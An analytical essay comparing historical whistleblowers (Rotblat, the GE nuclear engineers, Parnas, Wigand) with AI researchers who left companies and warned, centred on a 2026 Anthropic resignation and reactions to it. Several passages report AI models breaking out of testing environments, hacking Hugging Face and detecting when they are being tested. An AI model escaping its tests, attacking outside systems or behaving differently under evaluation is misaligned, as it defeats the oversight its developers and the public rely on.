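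Omar believes that the laboratory's model is unsafe and posts unpublished details of how its safeguards work and a method for getting past them. In the United States, the laboratory could sue him for breach of contract and for revealing trade secrets, even if he is right about the danger. A British tribunal would ask whether the post was reasonable and probably decide that it wasn't, because he could have described the flaw without showing everybody how to exploit it. Under the EU directive, he would have to show that he had reasonable grounds to believe the details were necessary to reveal a breach, and he would fail for the same reason. But if Omar had sent the same material in confidence to California's Attorney General, solely as evidence that the laboratory had broken SB 53, he would have been immune from any trade-secret claim over it.

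## Scientists who spoke out after leaving weapons, nuclear power and tobacco work

Scientists in other fields faced similar choices long before AI researchers did. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and published his reasons in 1985. Three General Electric engineers resigned together in 1976 and campaigned against the kind of reactor they had helped build. The computer scientist David Parnas quit a missile-defence panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for such a system. Jeffrey Wigand, whom a tobacco company fired in 1993, broke a confidentiality agreement to describe the company's research.

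| | Rotblat | GE engineers | Parnas | Wigand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised it inside first? | Told the head of the British team | They said yes; GE said no | Sent essays with his resignation letter | Said he had objected to an additive |
| What restricted him or them? | Wartime secrecy and an order to hide his reason | GE's secrecy about internal studies | Military secrecy rules | A lifelong confidentiality agreement |
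| Disclosed what, to whom? | His reasons, to the public, 40 years later | Design problems, to the press and Congress | An argument from public facts, to the press and Congress | Company research, to a regulator, a court and television |
| Lost or kept? | Kept a career in physics | Lost well-paid jobs | Lost a daily fee, kept a professorship | Lost a $300,000 salary, then faced a lawsuit |
| What followed? | The bomb project continued | Regulators reviewed the claims | The panel disagreed; nobody built the system | The industry settled with the states |

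### Rotblat's forty-year delay

Rotblat, who was Polish, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, describes this as a disagreeable shock. But he asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory only late that year, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their own project.

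The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file of purported evidence that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, but he could disprove the spying charge because agents had recorded plainly false dates and conversations. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to an article published in The New York Review of Books after his death. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

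That order explains his silence at Los Alamos, but it hardly explains his silence over the next forty years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about it. He wrote the article only after an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* made it a condition of doing something Rotblat had asked of him.

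Rotblat's reasons for leaving could have been most useful to his colleagues in the seven months between his departure and the first bomb test. Many of them had also joined because they feared a German bomb, and his example might have made them ask whether they still had a reason to stay, though it probably wouldn't have stopped the project. Rotblat later wrote that some stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

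The delay also made his account harder to check. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on a train to New York as he left. In the 1989 interview he insisted he had heard about the Germans in October 1944, but the historian questioning him thought nobody had known that early. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with his published account. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure "far more complicated" than the article suggests, "but no less noble". For example, James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw advantages for British physics in having him back in Liverpool. People often leave a job for several reasons, so this doesn't mean Rotblat made up the ones he gave. But if he had published his reasons in 1946, others who had been there could have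 corrected him.

Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons, which let him avoid a fight with the security services and rebuild the physics department in Liverpool. He did speak out about the danger. After the war he helped to organise a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy, which 170,000 people visited, according to Lizka's *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*.

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. A Japanese scientist told Rotblat that about 60% of the dust was rare-earth isotopes, which splitting uranium produces in large amounts. Rotblat inferred that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which made it far dirtier than people had supposed. Brown says Rotblat used no inside knowledge, but the British government worried that the Americans would see his report as another leak by a veteran of the bomb project.

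Ruth could have the same trouble if she uses published papers to work out something that is also in her old laboratory's files. She should publish every step of her reasoning so that anyone can see she didn't need the files.

### The General Electric engineers

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California on 2 February 1976. Minor (1976) gave a field warning in his letter to his manager, calling nuclear reactors and weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". Later that month, the three men made much more specific claims to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, alongside an engineer who had just left the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

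They said, among other things, that pipes distributing water inside GE's reactors were cracking, that parts of the core were vibrating, and that the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material, might not withstand the forces of an accident. GE answered these claims one by one at a public meeting of the regulator's safety advisers, recorded in the NRC's *Working Group No. 4* (1976). It had inspected the pipes in twenty plants and found cracks in six. The engineers had said that operators could not detect a cracked pipe while the reactor was running. GE agreed but considered the cracks less serious than the engineers did, saying that a badly broken pipe would make the reactor's power uneven, which instruments would show.

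The engineers also objected that GE tested its emergency core-cooling sprays in cold air, although in an accident they would have to work in steam. GE replied that it tested the whole spray system in air, with fans to imitate rising steam, and also tested single nozzles in real steam. It acknowledged that Swedish tests in 1974 had found that steam could narrow the spray, and that some of its own nozzles had the same problem. GE thought this made little difference, because the sprays from many nozzles overlapped and water rising from below would cool the core anyway.

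GE's representative told the meeting that the industry's critics had "not come up with a single new issue". Eighteen days later, the same advisers told Congress that most of the issues were familiar, but listed six they had not considered before (NRC, *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, 1976). The regulator's staff had already looked at four of these and found no problem. The list also included the spray tests, which GE had discussed with the staff in 1974, but the advisers had never received the minutes. The staff did not think the tests revealed a significant danger, though GE was still studying its oldest reactors. The engineers had at least brought the matter to experts who should have heard about it earlier.

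An old issue may still be unsolved. NIRS, the campaign group that produced *boiling water reactors*, has published memos from 1972 in which one federal safety official recommended that the government stop licensing the type of containment used in these reactors. Another official agreed with him but rejected the idea because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power".

The six issues also included out-of-date training simulators, a concern the staff had dismissed, and the lack of a standard control room. Three years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission blamed poor operator training and a confusing control room, among other things. The engineers had not predicted the accident, and that reactor was a different type from another manufacturer, but these two concerns now seemed better founded than they had in 1976.

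The engineers also implied that GE was hiding safety problems in an internal study called the Reed Report. General Electric (1978) described it as a study of how to make its reactors more competitive, not a safety review. GE had identified 27 issues in the study that it might have had to report, and concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already knew about all those that affected safety. Within a week of the engineers' testimony, two senior NRC specialists read the whole study at GE's offices and found no new safety concerns. GE did not release it to the public until July 1987, according to the NRC.

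This is a useful model for a charge like Paul's because the regulator could check confidential evidence within days without publishing GE's commercial secrets. But outsiders had to trust the regulator, and the engineers thought it was too easily satisfied.

The charge that the three had become campaigners was largely true. TIME's *The San Jose Three* reported that they had decided to resign in December but waited, and that they planned the announcement with James Burch, who ran a group urging Californians to vote in June for limits on nuclear power. All four belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, which taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the dangers. The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but GE said they had never raised any broad concern.

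None of this affects whether six plants had cracked pipes. It matters more for Minor's claim about all life on the planet, because readers had to rely on his judgement, which a campaign might have influenced. GE pointed out that hundreds of people in the industry thought reactors could operate safely. But people who think reactors are unsafe are less likely to take jobs building them, so the number who stayed was weak evidence too.

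Californians rejected the proposed limits by about two to one, although the state legislature had just passed milder restrictions. The engineers became famous again in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* was too generous in crediting them with foreseeing it. Fukushima does support their general worry that the containment was too weak, but the disaster began when a tsunami cut off the power for cooling, and their testimony was about the forces that a burst pipe would release.

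### Parnas and software nobody could test

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. In 1985 the office running it asked Parnas and eight other scientists to advise on its computers for $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June, within weeks of joining. He had consulted for the Navy's research laboratory since 1972, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of all military work.

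In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas published the argument from eight short essays he had sent with his resignation letter. Engineers can trust a bridge partly because a slightly heavier lorry bends it only slightly more, so they can test a few loads and infer what happens in between. A program, however, can work perfectly in a million situations and fail completely in the next.

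Testing every situation is usually impossible. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, there are about a trillion combinations, and a computer that tests a million a second needs 13 days to try them all. With 60 conditions, it needs more than 36,000 years.

Programmers normally cope with this by using a program and correcting the errors they find. Parnas argued that they couldn't do so here, because they couldn't know exactly how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave and couldn't rehearse a nuclear war. A real attack would be over too quickly for anyone to fix the software. He didn't think mathematical proofs would solve the problem either. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but nobody could be sure the specification was right for an attack they had never seen.

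Parnas had a secret clearance, but this argument used no secret information, so any computer scientist could check it. It was also general enough that his opponents couldn't answer it just by hinting at a classified design.

Some critics thought he had judged the idea too hastily, since the panel's job was to explore the problems and try to solve them. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, said that "there are other opinions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. The panel answered more fully in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *The Eastport Study Group Report* (1986), which concluded that suitable software was achievable if designers built the system from loosely connected parts. Each battle station would fight largely on its own, so engineers could test one station at a time, and a failure in one would not bring down the rest.

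This was a serious reply, but it only partly answered Parnas. Losing five of 100 stations may not matter much if they fail independently, but all 100 may fail together if they run the same program and meet the same unexpected decoy. Engineers testing a single station would still have to guess what the attack would look like.

The two sides also wanted different things from the system. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Parnas told Congress the country could never have confidence in the software. That was a strong objection to a shield meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete, but a weaker one to a defence that might stop half the missiles and so make an attack less tempting.

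Parnas gave up his fees but kept his university post, so his resignation was not very strong evidence of his sincerity. But readers could judge his argument about software without relying on his sincerity. They had less evidence for judging his accusations about people. According to the introduction to Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he believed that the public was being misled and did not want to take part in the fraud. A claim that other scientists were knowingly misleading the public needs evidence about what they believed, which an argument about software cannot provide.

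Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the system was never built. That doesn't prove Parnas right, because the plan also faced enormous costs and unsolved problems with its weapons, and then the Cold War ended.

### Wigand's agreement and the attack on his character

Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1989. He later said he had objected to the company flavouring pipe tobacco with coumarin, which had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The company fired him in March 1993 and disputed his account. He left with a severance package that included health insurance, which he needed because one of his daughters had a serious medical condition. When the company sued him that autumn for discussing the package with a former colleague, he signed a stricter agreement that bound him for life.

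In 1994 Wigand began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration, which was investigating whether tobacco companies manipulated nicotine. In August 1995 he recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Although CBS had not signed his contract with Brown & Williamson, the network's lawyers feared that the company would sue CBS for encouraging him to break it. In November CBS broadcast a version without the interview. Paul could have the same problem if a newspaper's lawyers decided that his story was too risky to print.

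Later that month Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and obtained a court order in Kentucky to stop him from revealing its secrets. He testified anyway in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies, risking jail when he returned home. He said under oath that the company used ammonia compounds to increase the effect of nicotine and that a company lawyer had removed damaging material from the minutes of a research meeting. He also accused the company's former chief executive of lying to Congress about whether nicotine was addictive. *The Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview about a week later.

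Brown & Williamson's investigators meanwhile put together a 500-page file on his private life and past, which the company gave to reporters. The *Journal* checked the file's main claims and found scant or contradictory evidence for many of the serious ones. Some were false, including a claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting.

A witness's character is sometimes relevant. If only Wigand could say what happened at a meeting, a proven habit of lying would be a good reason to doubt him, but a quarrel at home would not. CBS had also paid him as a consultant on an earlier story about another tobacco company, and viewers were entitled to know that.

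Nobody had to rely on his word for his most important claim, that Brown & Williamson knew nicotine was addictive. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, and researchers published them in 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer described nicotine as addictive. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public about nicotine for decades.

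Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against Wigand as part of a wider settlement proposed in 1997. The next year the industry agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Wigand's testimony helped the states, but Mississippi had sued more than a year before he testified, and the copied documents might have been enough without him. By then he was a schoolteacher earning about a tenth of his old salary.

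Today the federal trade-secret immunity would probably cover his confidential reports to the Food and Drug Administration, but not his television interview.

### Why these cases are remembered

These people were most effective when others could check their claims. GE's inspections confirmed the cracks, computer scientists could follow Parnas's reasoning, and company documents supported Wigand. Their personal losses are a poor guide to who was right. Wigand lost far more than Parnas, but that doesn't make his claims about nicotine better founded than Parnas's claims about software.

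The cases can't show how often people who leave and warn are right, because most of those who were wrong have been forgotten. Suppose 1,000 insiders leave their jobs and issue warnings, and 100 of them are right. If the public remembers half of the correct warnings but only 2% of the wrong ones, it remembers 50 correct warnings and 18 wrong ones. About 74% of the remembered warnings are then correct, compared with 10% of all the warnings. Larger collections of cases reduce this problem only if they include people who never became famous.

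Fame also depends on things that have little to do with the original warning. Wigand became the subject of a Hollywood film, a tsunami put the GE engineers back in the news, and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his later work against nuclear weapons. People often call Rotblat the only scientist who left the bomb project on moral grounds, but the official reason for his departure was concern for his wife. If he had not become prominent, the *Bulletin* might never have pressed him for the real reason. Other scientists may also have left for moral reasons, given a family excuse, and never been asked about it later.

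## AI researchers who left and warned about the whole field

The best-known researchers to leave AI companies and warn about the whole field have disclosed very little. Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon released no documents or secret test results, and most of their arguments were already public. They differed mainly in what they thought of their employers.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Google

Hinton helped develop the methods for training neural networks on which modern AI depends. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. *The New York Times* broke the news, and Hinton thought its report implied that he had left to criticise Google. He corrected this on Twitter, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He told the BBC that his age was another reason, and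 that people would find his praise of Google more credible once he no longer worked there.

He warned about the technology. He had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but now thought it could happen much sooner. He also feared that competition between Google, Microsoft and others would become a race that only global regulation could stop.

Hinton's explanation didn't depend on a contract. A famous employee who calls his company's main technology dangerous can embarrass his colleagues and affect the share price, and a considerate person will hold back out of what Hirschman would have called loyalty, even if no one tells him to.

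Hinton's praise for Google made it hard to dismiss his warning as a grievance and gave the company little reason to fight him. But the praise was as hard for outsiders to check as an accusation would have been. Readers tend to accept praise on less evidence, perhaps because it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

Hinton's praise for Google is in some tension with his warning, since Google was one of the companies in the race he feared. He could reply that a company may behave well in a race it can't stop by itself. Three years later, Coxon drew the opposite conclusion about much the same race.

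### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had already given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

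CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the rest of his thread. Coxon expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions".

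Coxon had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, notes that many of the prominent researchers who left with public warnings before him had worked on safety. Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared, and he said he "definitely" regretted it, although the world had looked very different three years earlier.

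Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up all his Anthropic equity because he left after four months and it starts to vest after six. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would mean he stayed only about two months. Critics often suspect that talk of terrifyingly powerful AI is advertising, and Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still has equity in OpenAI, however, so a weaker version of that suspicion remains.

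No single discovery made him leave. He told TIME that things were obviously speeding up and were "not under control". As evidence of the speed, he cited OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 AI agents, running at once for 88 hours, to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. He feared that if AI research sped up in the same way, each generation of models would help build the next one faster. As evidence of the lack of control, he cited the OpenAI models that had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. He also told Mills it was now "just a daily fact" of the work that models detect when someone is testing them.

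Readers could assess most of this case without trusting Coxon, because the mathematics and the hack were public. His inside knowledge was more about people than about the technology. He reported private fears and an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which colleagues accepted the race and tried to do their part of it safely. He didn't name the frightened executives, which was considerate but meant that outsiders couldn't ask them about their fears.

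Coxon had discussed his decision with many colleagues, and he said people at Anthropic debated the risks openly. Anthropic had also promised in 2024 that non-disparagement terms would not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

### Whether Coxon accused Anthropic of wrongdoing

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models.

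This can be consistent with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. A mountain guide who checks every rope may still be irresponsible to lead a group up a slope where an avalanche is likely. Coxon appears to have been making this kind of complaint about Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, read him similarly. She wrote that he had not called the companies' safety work fake, but had said that it was inadequate given the pressure on it and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

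The resignation expressed a moral judgement about joining the race and a forecast of what racing would do to Anthropic, so it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that the company skipped a test or broke a promise. Hinton and Coxon could agree on nearly every fact about the race and still disagree about whether a company taking part in it can be called responsible.

Coxon did not clear Anthropic either. He was there for only four months, and he worked on training models, not on checking them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic cut a serious corner in that time, and a 30% chance that someone in Coxon's job would have noticed if it had. Learning that he noticed nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 41%.

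Anthropic admitted over the summer that its own models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. It assured Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that assurance while the company withheld the logs. Releasing them would give the public better evidence of Anthropic's conduct than more resignation letters would.

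Coxon's accusation reached far more people than his qualification. By 10 September his post had over 150 million views (Forlini, 2026), whereas his statement that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety was one line in an interview. Including that line in the thread would have been fairer to his former colleagues. He also told TIME that many more of OpenAI's staff were there "just for money" or hadn't thought about the stakes. That may be true, but he was generalising about hundreds of people's motives and gave readers no way to test the claim.

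### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two people who lead safety research at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon within a day and kept their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Coxon was "correct", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

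Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks said they build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks added that existing methods can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

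These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people in the laboratories believe. They are weaker evidence that the beliefs are right, because Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments. Marks also said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. An anonymous survey inside the laboratories could test this and would be more informative than any one employee's impressions.

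Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's 10% covered ten years. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030. A 4% chance of human extinction is still appalling, but many people who shared both posts probably thought the two men had given the same forecast.

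Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control. But those questions set no deadline, and someone who expects a 10% risk spread over several centuries is far less alarmed than Hubinger.

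Reporters can appraise some of the insiders' claims. They can't validate a forecast of extinction, but they can ask Anthropic what its plan for aligning a superintelligence is, and ask independent experts whether the plan would work. Axios's reporters were therefore too pessimistic when they called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", even after months of talking to people in these companies who sounded increasingly frightened.

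Hubinger and Marks made almost all the same points as Coxon without resigning, so at Anthropic, at least, researchers didn't have to leave before warning about the whole field. They did have the advantage of speaking after his resignation had drawn attention and he had taken the first risk. Neither of them called Anthropic irresponsible, which would be much harder for a current employee to say and then defend to colleagues.

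Their decision to stay also shows that a person's estimate of the danger does little to determine what they do about it. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed that the risk was intolerably high. Hubinger could believe that his work reduced the risk, but someone who makes pretraining more effective would find that much harder to believe about their own work.

### Amodei's essay and the critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on his website on 12 September. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Slashdot's repost of a *New York Times* report, described it as a 3,800-word call for a global slowdown. In Amodei's words, "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also thought large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic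 CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

Amodei thus accepted much of Coxon's warning about the field, without having to accept the judgement on his company. A chief executive can want every company to slow down and still think it would be a mistake to slow down alone. Every company in the race can say this, so it matters a great deal what each would give up in an agreement and who would check that it had.

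Commentators attacked the essay from both sides. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) told him to "shut up and dribble" and suggested he must be the country's most annoying chief executive.

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed Coxon's thread as "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon replied that people only had to look at the public statements of the companies' leaders, several of whom had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That is a fair answer to the charge that his views are eccentric, though the leaders could be wrong too.

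Forlini complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question of what anyone should do. This was partly unfair, because he had written in his thread that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that agreements on pace between American laboratories had become more realistic since the Hugging Face attack. He also told TIME that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to build their successors. But these are requests to companies and governments, and a frightened reader who works in neither would have found very little to do.

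The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most substantial criticism of the reasoning. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that phrases like "AI could kill all humans" lump together very different systems. He described an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and sends back the result. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The ones that caused trouble over the summer, he argued, had hacking tools, a model with its usual refusals removed, few limits on their actions, and days to run without supervision. He thought the companies could stop making that kind of agent more powerful and lose almost no revenue.

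Newport is right that a warning should identify what is dangerous. Unsupervised agents with hacking tools are much easier to regulate than "AI". But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and a company that gives up such tests will know less about what criminals could do with its models. Some of the most valuable work also requires agents that run for a long time, as the 88-hour attempt at Navier–Stokes did. Companies would probably find those agents harder to give up than Newport suggests.

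Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are uneven. This is his real disagreement with Coxon. The recent results in mathematics make it harder to argue that those abilities have a low limit, although a system can be brilliant at proofs and still fail at other things it would need to do to escape human control. Newport accuses the companies of reckless disregard for public safety and thinks Congress might act, so he is harsher than Coxon on responsibility.

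But he was careless in describing the people he criticised. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had declared "no interest in stopping", although Marks had written that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Departures from Google DeepMind

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in the same month that Coxon left Anthropic. Both had worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which they co-wrote with colleagues in late 2025, explained that DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards methods that might solve particular safety problems.

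Their work gave them different inside knowledge from Coxon's, because interpretability researchers see how well the tools for inspecting models work, while pretraining researchers see how quickly models are improving. Outsiders can check much of what interpretability researchers learn, because their teams publish many of their methods and other scientists can try them on models whose weights are public. If someone from such a team warns that nobody can yet tell what goals a powerful model has, readers can start with the published results and then ask what else the researcher saw inside the company.

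*Why I Left Google DeepMind* relies only partly on inside knowledge. Demis Hassabis and his policy staff could confirm or deny that they received the proposal, but readers can judge from public information whether Google should have signed its deal with the Pentagon.

DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause also gives anyone who signed it a reason to write in general terms, even when the worry is specific.

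### What the warnings changed

Governments paid much more attention to AI in the months after Hinton left Google, but this is poor evidence that he caused it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and politicians had seen their constituents use it all winter.

Coxon's resignation is easier to study because so much happened within a few months.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic suggests a slowdown if competitors agree and someone can enforce it |
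| July | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow automated AI development |
| August | Amodei supports a central AI regulator; Casar questions Anthropic about its incidents |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours voluntary slowing and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Senator Bernie Sanders says he will soon introduce a bill to pause AI development |
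| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had already reported Anthropic's conditional support for a slowdown in June, so Coxon does not appear to have pushed the company into calling for one, as the last three rows alone might suggest. That month Amodei also wrote an essay comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. In August he endorsed a regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

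Amodei's position became more urgent between June and September. Coxon may have contributed, but so may the escaped models, the staff letter and Pachocki's statement. The resignation probably affected when Amodei published, and how many people noticed, more than what he believed. Drafts of the essay from before 8 September would help settle this, if Anthropic released them.

Sanders responded to Coxon more directly, agreeing with him publicly and saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). But Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, so Coxon gave him a better argument for a position he already held. He might well have proposed a similar bill without it, though perhaps later and with less attention.

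The statements by Hubinger and Marks are the effect that can most confidently be attributed to Coxon, because both men were replying to his post. They might have said the same things eventually, but without it, two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers probably would not have said them that night.

His warning spread so widely partly because of luck. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had said much the same before without causing a similar reaction. Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, since the public had just learned that AI models could break out of their tests. If he had posted the same words a year earlier, they might have been just as right or wrong but reached far fewer people.

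The companies had already paused some training and testing over the summer while they investigated those incidents, so Coxon wasn't responsible for the pauses. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

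## AI researchers who made charges about their own employer

A charge against one company, unlike Coxon's warning about the field, usually depends on records that only the company holds. Outsiders can do little with the charge unless it is specific enough for someone with access to them to check.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru was co-leading a Google team that studied AI ethics. With colleagues at Google and the University of Washington, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT. They argued that these models take a lot of energy to train, absorb prejudices from huge collections of unchecked text, and write so fluently that readers wrongly assume the models understand language.

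In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and what exactly they had said. If Google refused to tell her, she would agree a date to leave after preparing her team. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. On 2 December Google answered that it would not meet her conditions and that it accepted her resignation. It ended her job immediately, because it considered parts of the group email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

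Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. The two sides largely agreed on what the emails said. Gebru had offered to leave on a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google made her departure effective that day, citing her conduct. Employers do that when they dismiss someone, so "dismissed" seems more accurate than "resigned", although Google could reasonably have expected her to leave soon anyway.

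Her main charge was that Google had suppressed research that reflected badly on a technology it hoped to profit from. Dean replied that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that late submissions were common and that Google seldom objected to them.

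Outsiders could check part of this dispute once the paper came out in March 2021. It repeats another team's estimate that one way of developing a model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers led by David Patterson later calculated that the true figure for Google's own version was about 88 times smaller. Gebru could not have known from published work that the estimate was so far off, and scientists normally correct such errors without withdrawing the paper.

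None of this shows why the managers acted, and Google did not publish the reviewers' comments. The best outside evidence came that December from Reuters, which reported, partly from internal documents, that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" and in at least three cases had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. This makes Gebru's charge more plausible but does not prove it for her paper.

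In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure and changed some of its procedures, but kept the findings private. It also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led a team with Gebru and had used software to search her own work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. An employee who collects evidence against her employer can easily break a company rule, and the company can then dismiss her for that.

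### Jan Leike and OpenAI's safety resources

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

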